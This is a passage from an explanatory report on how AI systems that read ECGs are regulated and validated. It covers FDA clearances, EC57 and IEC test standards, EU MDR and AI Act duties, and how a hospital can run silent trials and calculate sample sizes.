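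Human-factors testing can partly show whether users will remember that warning. Viz.ai asked 16 users to work through two scenarios. All understood that an alert was not a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the alert and reviewed the ECG. The participants were cardiologists, though other doctors may also use the software. The FDA considered testing with cardiologists adequate because non-specialists would probably refer more patients for tests. That may be true when the software raises an alert, but when it doesn't, a non-specialist may be more easily reassured than a cardiologist.

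### Tempus ECG-PH

Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-PH* (2026) reproduces the FDA's clearance letter and the company's public summary for a newer product under the same regulation. Tempus trained its network on 532,528 ECGs and tested it on 1,016 from three US sites. Before the test, it required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 70% for sensitivity and above 60% for specificity. This is stricter than requiring only the measured values to exceed those limits, because a small study has a wide interval, which can extend below the limit even when the measured value is above it.

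The software passed comfortably on sensitivity (87.9%, lower end 85.1%) and more narrowly on specificity (71.5%, lower end 65.6%).

| | Viz HCM | Tempus ECG-PH |
|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo, 2023 | 510(k), 2026 |
| ECGs in the test | 3,196 | 1,016 |
| Share of test ECGs with the disease | 9% | 74% |
| Assumed prevalence in use | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 87.9% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 71.5% |
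| PPV in use | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 | 10 | 318 |

The two products have nearly the same PPV but would create very different amounts of work. Tempus ECG-PH is meant for patients aged 40 or over with symptoms such as breathlessness, and it would flag almost a third of them. Software that only just met both limits, with 70% sensitivity and 60% specificity, would flag 42% of them, and about one flag in eleven would be correct. The special controls require a company to justify such limits by the risks of follow-up, but the public summary contains no justification. The label warns doctors not to order an invasive catheter test based on the software's result alone, but a hospital would still need a lot of capacity for ultrasound scans.

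The headline sensitivity of 87.9% also applies to a narrower group than the approved use. The software is approved to detect an average pressure above 20 mmHg in the lung arteries, but that figure counts only people with at least 25 mmHg on a catheter test or a clearly abnormal ultrasound result. In the published counts, the software flagged 74 of the 129 people between these two pressure thresholds (57%). Including them lowers the sensitivity to 82.7%.

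The test may also have been easier than ordinary practice because it left out people with borderline ultrasound results, whose diagnosis is least certain. In people who had only an ultrasound scan, Tempus counted a blood-flow speed above 3.4 metres a second as pulmonary hypertension and 2.8 or less as one of the signs of its absence. People with speeds in between were in neither group. Among people who had the definitive catheter test, specificity was 65.2% (confidence interval 49.8% to 78.6%). Judging from the percentages, only 46 people without the disease had that test.

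Tempus reports that each site contributed more than 340 patient records, or at least 1,023 in total, but it analysed 1,016 ECGs. At least seven records seem to be missing from the analysis, and the summary gives no reason. Unreadable recordings are one possible explanation.

#### Restrictions on the input

Tempus limits the recordings that its software will accept or that clinicians should give it:

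- The ECG must be a ten-second resting recording from a healthcare facility, with 500 samples a second.
- The electrodes must be the wet silver/silver-chloride type, with conductive gel or paste.
- The ECG machine must be a compatible model.
- The high-pass filter must have a cut-off between 0.05 and 0.67 Hz, and the low-pass filter one between 40 and 150 Hz.
- The heart must not be under the control of a pacemaker.

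Restricting which recordings the network may be used on is a sensible way to deal with dataset shift, and a company should exclude watches and dry electrodes if it has not tested its network on them. The permitted filter settings still differ considerably, though, and Tempus's public summary does not report results separately by setting, machine or site. The special controls require the company to analyse sites and recording systems separately, but the summary breaks down results only by type of reference test and by patient characteristics.

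The software checks the format and quality of each recording and returns "unclassifiable" if the input is unsuitable. Tempus does not report how often this happened, so a hospital can't work out what share of all patients with pulmonary hypertension the software would find.

Tempus warns against testing the same patient again within 12 months, because it has not validated repeated tests. If a recording made with the chest electrodes too high passed the check and caused the software to miss the disease, this warning would rule out retesting with a corrected ECG the next day.

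#### Did Tempus test for noise?

The public summary describes software checks, cybersecurity testing and a human-factors assessment, but no noise stress test. Tempus may still have run one, because a 510(k) summary is short and the FDA reviews a much longer file that the company can keep largely confidential. The special controls call for evidence of consistent output over the full range of inputs, and adding noise to clean ECGs would be an obvious way to provide some of it. Tempus could have included such a test among its general software tests without naming it.

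It is also possible that the FDA accepted other evidence, such as the real ECGs in the clinical study, some of which may have been noisy. To find out how much accuracy the software loses at a given signal-to-noise ratio, a buyer has to ask the company.

### Changing a model after clearance

Normally, a company needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews certain changes in advance, and the tests the company will use to check them. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

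The plan for Tempus ECG-PH allows Tempus to retrain the network on the original data plus new data and to support more models of ECG machine. Tempus must test each new version under the same clinical protocol as the original, keep the test data separate from the training data, compare the results with the performance of the cleared version, and update the label. If Tempus departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance.

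Under the plan, Tempus will finish training each version of the network and lock it before release, so the network cannot learn continuously from patients in hospitals. A locked version stays the same while people use it, but Tempus may later replace it.

PCCPs make it easier to improve a device, since a company might otherwise leave a known weakness in place to avoid another application. But a new version could do as well as the old one on average and worse in a particular group. On Viz HCM's test set, for example, a retrained model could detect the disease in ten more men and ten fewer women without changing overall sensitivity. The plan therefore needs performance limits for important patient groups and ECG machines as well as overall. Tempus's public summary doesn't give enough detail to show whether its plan has them.

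The FDA has also started to build these plans into device types. In June 2026 it published an order in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative* (2026), for a type of imaging software whose name includes the term "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP).

### Queen of Hearts

Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the FDA had granted De Novo authorisation to Queen of Hearts, its network for detecting blocked coronary arteries. The company calls this the first FDA authorisation for an AI-ECG system that detects acute heart attacks needing urgent review by a cardiologist.

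Because Queen of Hearts came through the De Novo route, it belongs to a new device type with its own special controls. The Viz HCM controls would have fit poorly because they cover software that suggests further tests, usually for a disease that has developed over years. An alert about a blocked artery can influence a decision within minutes, and a missing alert could lead a doctor to send a patient home. Suitable controls would have to address both missed heart attacks and false alarms. They would also have to cover patients whose ECGs had not already raised concern, among whom the network misses more blockages.

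The FDA's decision summary for a De Novo device gives the approved use, the test population and the special controls. It is a better guide for buyers than the company's advertising. On its product page, *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*, Powerful Medical claims 100% sensitivity for heart attacks that meet the standard STEMI criteria. Lindow and colleagues found 93% sensitivity for these heart attacks in the Swedish emergency departments they studied.

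The authorisation also doesn't cover the other modules in the company's PMcardio app, including those for weak pumping and heart rhythms. These remain investigational in the United States. The page says users can analyse any image of a twelve-lead ECG, but adds that some functions may not be available in every region. An American hospital should confirm that the authorised use includes photographs of ECGs before its staff start taking them.

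### FDA guidance

Special controls are binding, but guidance documents only give the FDA's current recommendations. A company can take another approach if it satisfies the law, though most follow the guidance because that makes the review more predictable.

The FDA guidance most relevant to AI-ECG systems, on AI-enabled devices, is still a draft. It was published in January 2025 and contains recommendations for managing a device over its whole life and for what a company should submit before sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months. The guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) has been final since December 2024.

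The guidance on clinical decision support, which explains the exemption for some advisory software, is also final. The FDA published a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The revision made the exemption more generous in some respects; for instance, the FDA now intends not to enforce its rules on certain programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The changes make little difference to AI-ECG systems, because analysing the signal is enough to make them devices.

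Models that write a full ECG report raise other questions, since one report can contain many findings and the wording can vary. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in August and asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It plans to draft guidance on the subject by autumn 2027.

### Are stored recordings enough?

The strongest practical argument for using stored ECGs is that many of these diseases are rare. To find 291 people with HCM at a prevalence of 0.2%, Viz.ai would have had to record and scan about 145,000 people. Few companies could afford that, and the study would take years. With archived data, a company can assemble enough cases to compare results by hospital, machine and sex. This type of software also only prompts a further test, so most of its mistakes should do little direct harm.

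Critics can reply that an archive contains only what clinicians recorded during ordinary care, so it can't show whether a patient who never had a scan had the condition. A retrospective test also can't show whether doctors follow the alerts. In the TRICORDER trial, for instance, clinicians rarely used the device, which no test on stored recordings would have predicted.

Both arguments have merit, but they concern different claims. Stored ECGs can support the claim that software detects a disease in readable recordings, but not the claim that it will lead to more diagnoses. The FDA does not require companies to prove the second claim, so clearance does not establish it.

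The FDA could ask for stronger evidence of accuracy without requiring prospective studies. Hospital archives contain many noisy ECGs and recordings with loose electrodes. A company could run its software on every ECG from a given period and report the unclassifiable results and the errors by machine and hospital. This would cost little more than the present tests, and the special controls already call for data of realistic quality. A tool that could delay emergency treatment needs stronger evidence, preferably from a study of consecutive new patients in which researchers also follow up those without an alert.

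Some proposals would reduce FDA oversight. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that they would still be regulated, but not by the FDA as commercial devices (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). In radiology, the FDA has asked for comments on a petition to exempt several kinds of AI software from 510(k) review (Federal Register, 2025).

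Exempting ECG software in this way would save companies time, particularly on small changes to established products. It would also give them one less occasion to publish results they might prefer not to advertise. For example, the 57.5% sensitivity in Salem is public because Viz.ai had to report each site separately to the FDA.

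## What do test standards and European rules require?

A hospital in the European Union can buy an AI-ECG system if it carries a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. An independent body normally has to check the maker's evidence before the mark is applied. But the law sets no minimum accuracy, and little of the evidence is public. The technical standards for ECG equipment don't make up for this, because they mostly test how well a program measures waves and finds heartbeats.

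### What the standards test

Following a standard is usually voluntary, but regulators accept compliance as evidence on the points the standard covers. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes separate standards for hospital ECG machines and portable recorders. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US body, publishes EC57, a method for testing rhythm software.

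| Standard | Applies to | What it tests in the software | Noise test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-2-25 | Diagnostic ECG machines | Heights and durations of waves | No |
| IEC 60601-2-47 | Portable recorders with continuous analysis | Beats and rhythms | Yes |
| EC57 | Rhythm and ST-segment software | Beats, rhythms and ST changes | Yes |
| IEC 80601-2-86 (draft) | All of these | All of these, plus diagnoses | Yes |

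*The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a review from the ECG companies GE Healthcare and Schiller, explains the test for hospital machines. The manufacturer runs the program on artificial ECGs with known wave heights and durations, and on a small set of real ones that experts have measured. The test checks the program's measurements but not its diagnosis, so a program that measured every wave correctly would pass even if it reported a heart attack in every patient. The test is also of little use for evaluating a neural network that goes straight from the voltages to a diagnosis.

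An older standard, IEC 60601-2-51, covered measurements in noise and diagnostic accuracy. The committee that merged it into IEC 60601-2-25 dropped both requirements because it thought they had limited value. According to the review, the group now writing the replacement considers them important and wants to make them mandatory.

### An EC57 test, step by step

AAMI (2012) describes EC57 as a protocol for a reproducible test on shared recordings, and AAMI reaffirmed it in 2020. PhysioNet distributes the reference software. To test how well a program finds ventricular ectopic beats (early beats from the lower chambers), a maker does the following:

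1. Take recordings in which experts have labelled every beat. The main sources are the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and a similar collection from the American Heart Association. EC57 also uses the MIT-BIH noise stress recordings, a set from Creighton University for ventricular fibrillation, and the European ST-T Database for ST changes.
2. Run the program and save the time and type of each beat it finds. The first five minutes don't count, so that the program can adjust to the patient.
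3. Pair each of the program's beats with an expert's beat. The two must lie within 150 milliseconds of each other, as PhysioNet explains.
4. Count the matches and mismatches. An expert's beat without a partner is a miss, and a program's beat without a partner is a false detection.

Suppose a recording has 2,000 beats after the first five minutes, 100 of them ventricular, and the program gives these results:

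| Experts' label | Program: normal | Program: ventricular | Program: no beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,885 | 10 | 5 |
| Ventricular | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| No beat | 3 | 20 | – |

The program found 1,990 of the 2,000 beats, a sensitivity of 99.5%. It reported 2,013 beats in all, so its positive predictivity (EC57's name for PPV, counted over beats instead of people) is 1,990/2,013, or 98.9%. For ventricular beats, sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%, and positive predictivity is 80/110, or 73%. A brochure with only the first pair of figures would not show that the program missed or mislabelled a fifth of the ventricular beats. EC57 doesn't use specificity for beat detection, because there is no way to count the times a program correctly reported no beat.

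PhysioNet's comparison program can mark each mismatch on the recording. For example, "Vn" means that the experts labelled a beat ventricular and the algorithm being tested labelled it normal. A reviewer can then check the trace to see whether noise caused the mismatch.

EC57 emphasises results for each recording because totals can mislead. If a program finds 990 of 1,000 ventricular beats in one patient and 2 of 10 in another, its total sensitivity is 98%, but its average sensitivity across the two patients is about 60%. According to AAMI, the protocol also compares runs of consecutive ectopic beats, which is important because a long run of ventricular beats is usually more dangerous than the same number scattered through the day.

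The EC57 method works for a neural network that labels beats, since it only compares the output with the experts' labels. But a good result is weaker evidence for a network than for an older program, because the network may have been trained on the public MIT-BIH recordings. EC57 also has no test for detecting heart disease that experts can't see in the trace.

IEC 60601-2-47 uses much the same tests for portable recorders. It doesn't apply to devices that record only intermittently (IEC, 2012), such as a watch that takes a 30-second ECG when the wearer touches it.

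### The draft replacement

The draft standard IEC 80601-2-86 would combine the IEC standards for hospital machines, patient monitors and portable recorders, and incorporate EC57. IEC registered the draft in May 2026, before a vote by member countries (IEC, 2026). Its scope includes watches and patches that record an ECG for diagnosis, but not fitness trackers that only measure heart rate for general wellness (IEC, 2026). BSI's *BS EN IEC 80601-2-86* confirms that the draft restores the requirements lost in the earlier merger.

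The draft also bases the tests on the software's purpose rather than the kind of machine it runs on. The 2021 review explains that a program counts as diagnostic if it interprets a twelve-lead ECG built from fewer leads. That would probably cover AliveCor's Kardia 12L, which, according to BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with ''ECG''*, received a CE mark in April 2026.

At the time of the review, the draft set no pass mark for accuracy. That is defensible, since a rhythm monitor and a heart-attack detector need different limits, but buyers can't tell from compliance alone whether a product is accurate enough. If makers published the noise results, buyers could still use them to compare products under the same conditions.

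The draft's test methods date from when ECG software followed written rules. The review suggests that makers can also apply them to neural networks, with larger datasets and extra analysis, but its authors knew of no suitable new public dataset. A company selling software to detect weak heart pumping would still have to assemble its own ECG recordings with matching ultrasound scans.

### Which class does the software belong to?

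The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software moves to class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

Queen of Hearts is part of the PMcardio platform, which its maker describes as class IIb in a press release, PMcardio (2025). Class III also seems possible under a plain reading of Rule 11, because a patient whom a doctor sends home with a blocked artery may die. But EU guidance also considers how much the software contributes to the decision. In a critical illness, software that makes the diagnosis is class III, while software that guides a clinician's next step is class IIb. Queen of Hearts may be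 in the lower class because a cardiologist still decides whether to do an angiogram.

### Clinical evaluation and notified bodies

Every maker must write a clinical evaluation, which sets out the evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. The maker has to plan the evaluation, collect the relevant data, including unfavourable results, judge their quality and fill any important gaps. For software, EU guidance asks for evidence of three things. In the case of Queen of Hearts, they would be roughly as follows:

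- ECG patterns really are associated with blocked arteries.
- The software reliably produces the intended output from the recordings it accepts.
- The output is accurate in the patients for whom the maker intends it.

A noise stress test would fit under the second of these, but the MDR doesn't specify one. It also doesn't set a minimum number of hospitals, whereas the US special controls set one for disease alerts. Makers of class III devices normally have to run a clinical investigation, while makers of class IIb devices can often rely on studies of stored ECGs. After a product goes on sale, its maker must keep collecting clinical data and, for class IIb, update a safety report at least once a year.

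The maker pays a notified body to check this work. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews technical files. For class IIb software, it must review the file of at least one product in each group of similar products before it issues a certificate, so it may not examine every product in detail. The MDR contains no accuracy limits for ECG software, so the decision also depends on the notified body's judgement.

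Makers have complained about unpredictable costs and delays. In *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, welcomed an EU regulation of 4 May 2026 meant to make these checks more predictable. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that the regulation's rules on quotations and deadlines will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and that notified bodies doubt they have the resources to comply.

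### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to check it. Only devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in class I, may avoid this classification, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Queen of Hearts therefore counts as high-risk.

The act covers several matters on which the MDR has little or no specific text:

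- Data governance: the training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible. They must reflect the setting in which people will use the system, and the maker must look for biases.
- Accuracy and robustness: the maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make it resilient to errors and faults. It must also protect the system against deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to mislead it.
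- Human oversight: users must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much.
- Logging: the system must record events automatically, so that people can trace a problem afterwards.

For an AI-ECG system, the EU AI Act's robustness requirement could reasonably cover noise, loose electrodes and unfamiliar machines. But the act doesn't specify a signal-to-noise ratio or a maximum loss of accuracy. Technical standards will have to provide such details, and their delay was one reason the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

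The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses that the act lists separately |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
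| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The uses listed separately include systems for triaging emergency patients. PMcardio's press release promotes the platform for emergency triage, so the platform could arguably also fall under the December 2027 date.

Systems on sale before the new rules start to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities, and it isn't clear whether every public hospital counts as one. The exemption spares makers from redoing the paperwork for an unchanged product, but it also gives them a reason to delay a major improvement, since the improved version would have to comply.

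The duties may change again before 2028. MedTech Europe wanted the MDR alone to govern medical AI, to avoid overlapping rules. EU legislators rejected that in May 2026, but the July regulation lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplication.

Industry now hopes to get the rest through a reform of the MDR, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* explains. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it kept most of the Commission's proposal. The Council of the EU says the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

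On the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It represents German testing companies, some of which earn fees as notified bodies, so it has an interest in more checks, while MedTech Europe's members have an interest in fewer. A single assessment under both laws would save work without weakening protection, provided that the AI Act's duties on training data and robustness are kept. Those duties are the most relevant to an ECG network at a new hospital, and the MDR doesn't spell them out.

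### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device rules still come from an older EU directive, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the British rules and registers devices, but it doesn't normally review an AI-ECG system's evidence before sale. The maker can get a certificate from a UK approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, or rely on a CE mark. Under 2023 legislation, Great Britain accepts devices certified under the MDR until 30 June 2030, and in July 2025 the MHRA announced plans to consult on accepting CE marks indefinitely.

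The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but a company that changes its software to comply with it will probably sell the same version to British hospitals.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) instead assesses whether a product is worth using in the National Health Service. Its recommendations can depend on which patients the product is for. In 2019 NICE found too little evidence to recommend KardiaMobile and similar single-lead devices for a one-off check of people with symptoms in primary care. In 2022 it recommended KardiaMobile as an option for people with suspected intermittent atrial fibrillation whom a clinician had referred for portable monitoring. Hospitals can buy legally marketed devices that NICE hasn't assessed, so a product without a NICE recommendation hasn't necessarily failed an assessment.

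### How much of the evidence is public?

The FDA's decision summary for Viz HCM gives sensitivity by hospital and by sex, along with details of how reviewers chose the cases. For class IIb software in the EU, an outsider can usually find only the following:

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Registration and certificate in Eudamed, the EU device database | Anyone, once the maker or notified body has entered it |
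| Clinical evaluation and technical file | The maker, the notified body and the authorities |
| Yearly safety report | The maker, the notified body and, on request, the authorities |
| Published studies and advertising | Anyone |

Much of Eudamed became mandatory on 28 May 2026, with extra time for products already on sale. Users can check in it that a certificate exists and which notified body issued it, but it doesn't contain the accuracy results behind a class IIb certificate. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so Powerful Medical doesn't have to provide one for Queen of Hearts, which is in class IIb. The AI Act's public database won't help much either, because it covers the uses the Act lists separately, not medical devices in general.

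The evidence behind a certificate is no more public in Britain. The MHRA's public register lists manufacturers and their devices but not test results. NICE does publish the evidence and reasoning behind its recommendations, so British buyers can read an independent review of the few ECG products it has assessed.

For other products, a buyer has to rely on journal papers and the maker's own claims. PMcardio's maker claims in a press release that the platform has "twice the sensitivity of the current standard of care" for heart attacks. The Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues broadly supports this, but the Portuguese study by Alves and colleagues doesn't. The notified body's assessment isn't public, so buyers can't tell whether it saw these studies.

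A European hospital may therefore learn more about Queen of Hearts from the FDA's decision summary than from any official European document. It would first have to check that the American product has the same version, approved use and accepted recordings as the one it is buying.

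## What should a hospital check before and after it turns a system on?

Regulators decide whether a company may sell an AI-ECG system, but they don't check how it performs with a particular hospital's patients, machines and staff. The hospital has to check that itself, and many don't. The American Heart Association (2025) cites a survey of American hospitals that use predictive AI of any kind. Only 61% had tested it on their own data before use, and fewer than half had tested it for bias.

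The association advises hospitals to check AI tools before, during and after installation, and to check riskier tools more thoroughly (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*). By that standard, an alert for a blocked artery needs much more local testing than a rhythm label that a cardiologist will confirm.

### Before buying

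The easiest check is to compare the approved use with the patients who would get the test. For example, Tempus ECG-PH is only for people who have heart-related symptoms but no known pulmonary hypertension (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). If a hospital ran it on every ECG taken before surgery, many of the patients would have no such symptoms. The hospital can count how many patients from a past month of ECGs would have qualified. If the electronic ECG orders don't record symptoms, the software can't select the right patients automatically, and staff will have to do it.

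The buyer should then list every ECG machine with its model, software version, sampling rate, filter settings and usual electrodes, and compare the list with the maker's requirements. It should also confirm that the product includes any software needed to standardise signals from different machines, a step that Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz consider critical. "Compatible" may mean only that the software can open the machine's files, so the buyer may want to ask for accuracy results from the same model of machine. It should also check whether the hospital's ECG archive exports the original trace or a filtered or compressed copy.

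External validation is more convincing if the researchers have no financial stake in the product and the patients resemble the hospital's own. The 2026 meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* recommends that studies publish the full table of correct and incorrect results at a threshold set in advance, along with accuracy at other thresholds. A hospital can use these figures to calculate the PPV for its own patients.

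The American Heart Association also has a laboratory that evaluates AI tools independently. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Hodson, 2026) describes the laboratory's report on a heart-ultrasound product from Ultromics. The report used data curated by another company and modelled what earlier diagnosis might achieve. Its headline result of 477 lives saved per 10,000 patients over five years is therefore a projection rather than an observed benefit, even though the data were independent.

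Average results can hide poor performance on noisy recordings or in particular groups of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram* recommends reporting results separately by age, sex, heart rhythm, other illnesses and recording setting. The hospital should also ask how many people with the disease were in each group. To assess performance on noisy recordings, it can reasonably ask for a stress test that adds recorded electrode-motion noise to ECGs at several signal-to-noise ratios, and for the method used to calculate those ratios.

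Lastly, the maker should state what share of ECGs the system can't classify, separately for people with and without the disease. The overall share also affects staff workload. If a hospital records 200 ECGs a day and the system rejects 5%, staff must repeat or review ten of them. If the maker can't supply these figures, the hospital should measure them before it buys the system.

### What published studies should report

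Much of this information should be in published studies, and several checklists tell researchers what to include.

| Checklist | Current version | Intended for | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | 40 |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Developing or evaluating a prediction model | 27 |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early use by clinicians | 27 |
| EHRA checklist | 2025 | AI for heart rhythm disorders | 29 |

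STARD-AI is the most useful of these for judging a system that detects existing disease. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. Researchers should name the make and model of the recording devices, say whether they fixed the threshold in advance, and explain how they handled unclear results and missing data. They should describe how any external test data differ from the training data, and report any checks for bias.

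Researchers can leave gaps when they fill in a reporting checklist. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study of sound recordings, the rows on sample size, bias and funding are blank. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions.

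The *TRIPOD+AI statement* replaces a 2015 checklist and covers both older statistical methods and machine learning. It would apply to a study of a network that estimates the risk of future atrial fibrillation. DECIDE-AI covers the stage when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. According to The Publication Plan's *DECIDE-AI* (2022), researchers should describe how the system fits into care, how users learned to work with it, how easy it was to use and what harm it might cause. These details matter to a hospital because an accurate system can fail if nobody uses it, as the TRICORDER trial showed.

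Heart rhythm specialists have their own checklist, which Svennberg, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Heart Rhythm Association (EHRA) and two other bodies in *State of the Art of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Electrophysiology in 2025*. One item covers whether researchers set a minimum signal quality and how they handled recordings below it.

Svennberg and colleagues then applied the checklist to studies from 2021 to 2024. Of 31 studies on atrial fibrillation, 65% explained how they handled poor or missing data, and 58% reported external validation. Among 18 studies on sudden cardiac death, the shares were 50% and 28%. A buyer will therefore often have to ask the maker for information missing from the paper. The percentages measure only whether studies covered a topic, not whether the results were good, so a study could follow every item even if its system missed half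 of the cases.

### A silent trial, step by step

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on live ECGs without showing clinicians the output. Unlike a test on stored recordings, this also tests the data connection and includes ECGs that staff might never have archived.

1. Write down which patients are eligible, what counts as the disease, which threshold applies and what results would be good enough. An ethics committee should normally review the plan, since some patients will have tests they would not otherwise need.
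2. Connect the software to the live ECG feed and store its output where the treating clinicians can't see it. Check that each result arrives promptly and goes to the right patient's record.
3. Include every eligible patient in order of arrival, at night and at weekends too. Don't exclude ECGs for noise or suspected electrode errors. Count the unclassifiable results and the ECGs that never reached the software.
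4. Give the reference test to everyone the system flags, and to random samples of those it doesn't flag and those with unclassifiable results. The people who read the reference tests should not know the system's answer.
5. Calculate accuracy with and without the unclassifiable results, and separately by sex, age group, ward and ECG machine.
6. Review the threshold, then apply the rule agreed in advance for stopping or going ahead.

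The random samples let the hospital estimate how many cases the system missed. Using only scans that doctors ordered anyway would be cheaper but would bring back the selection problem found in many accuracy studies.

A hospital that reviews its threshold may have little room to change it. Tempus ECG-PH gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a hospital can't see how close each patient was to the threshold. If a product has several authorised thresholds, the hospital can choose one using half of the data and check it on the other half. It should not set its own threshold without asking the maker, because it may fall outside the authorised use.

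A stopping rule prevents a hospital from continuing with a poor system just because it has spent money on it. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% and gives everyone the reference test. It could stop if the system misses 17 or more of the first 50 confirmed cases. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would miss that many only about 1% of the time. The hospital might also stop if a high share of results are unclassifiable or if any result is filed under the wrong patient.

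A silent trial is harder to justify for a system that detects heart attacks. If the software flags a blocked artery that the treating team has missed, the patient could lose heart muscle while the alert is withheld until the end of the trial. The trial plan could have a separate cardiologist check these alerts at once and call the team if the ECG looks dangerous. The trial would then not be completely silent, but the hospital can report how often the cardiologist called.

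### How many ECGs does the trial need?

The required number depends mainly on how precisely the hospital wants to measure sensitivity. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of $p$ and wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus $d$, the approximate number of people with the disease is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p \times (1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 90%, measured to within 5 percentage points:

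$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} = 138.3$$

The trial therefore needs 139 people with the disease. If 5% of eligible patients have it, the trial needs about 2,780 patients in total (139/0.05), with one ECG each. A hospital that records 50 eligible ECGs a day would need about eight weeks to collect them.

This is only an average, so the trial could include fewer than 139 cases by chance. To have a 95% chance of reaching 139, it would need about 3,200 ECGs. The hospital could instead continue the trial until it has 139 cases.

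The calculation also assumes that all 2,780 patients have the reference test, which few hospitals could afford. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 389 patients, 125 of them correctly, and miss 14 cases among the other 2,391. If the hospital tests everyone flagged and a random fifth of the rest, it needs about 867 reference tests instead of 2,780.

Scanning only a sample makes the estimate less precise. The hospital would expect to find about three missed cases in the sample, and each counts as five in the estimate. If it found one, the estimated sensitivity would be 125/130, or 96%. If it found five, it would be 125/150, or 83%. The margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to about 11. Scanning more of the people whose scores were just below the threshold can reduce the margin if the software shows scores and the analysis accounts for the uneven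 sampling.

Results for subgroups are even less precise. With 30 cases recorded on one model of ECG machine, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points even if everyone has the reference test. For a disease that affects 0.2% of patients, such as hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), finding 139 cases would take about 69,500 ECGs. A hospital is better off testing sensitivity for such a disease on stored ECGs from patients known to have it, although undiagnosed cases may be milder. A silent trial can still measure the alert rate and the share of unclassifiable results.

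### Recording the ECG and acting on the result

Better recordings can improve any system's results, and they cost little. Staff should clean and dry the skin, rub it lightly, and clip hair where an electrode won't stick. The patient should be warm, with arms and legs supported, to reduce muscle noise. Staff should throw away electrodes with dried-out gel.

V1 and V2 go in the fourth space between the ribs. To find it, staff can feel for the ridge near the top of the breastbone, where the second rib joins it. The second space is just below that rib, and the fourth is two spaces lower. Before removing the electrodes, staff should look at the trace and repeat the recording if a lead is flat, noisy or unexpectedly upside down. They should also note any deliberate change in electrode position, such as moving the arm electrodes to the torso.

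The hospital needs a rule for repeat recordings, since the system may flag one recording and not the other. If the first was faulty, the second should replace it. If both were good, someone should review the pair, because choosing the more reassuring answer would defeat the purpose of the alert.

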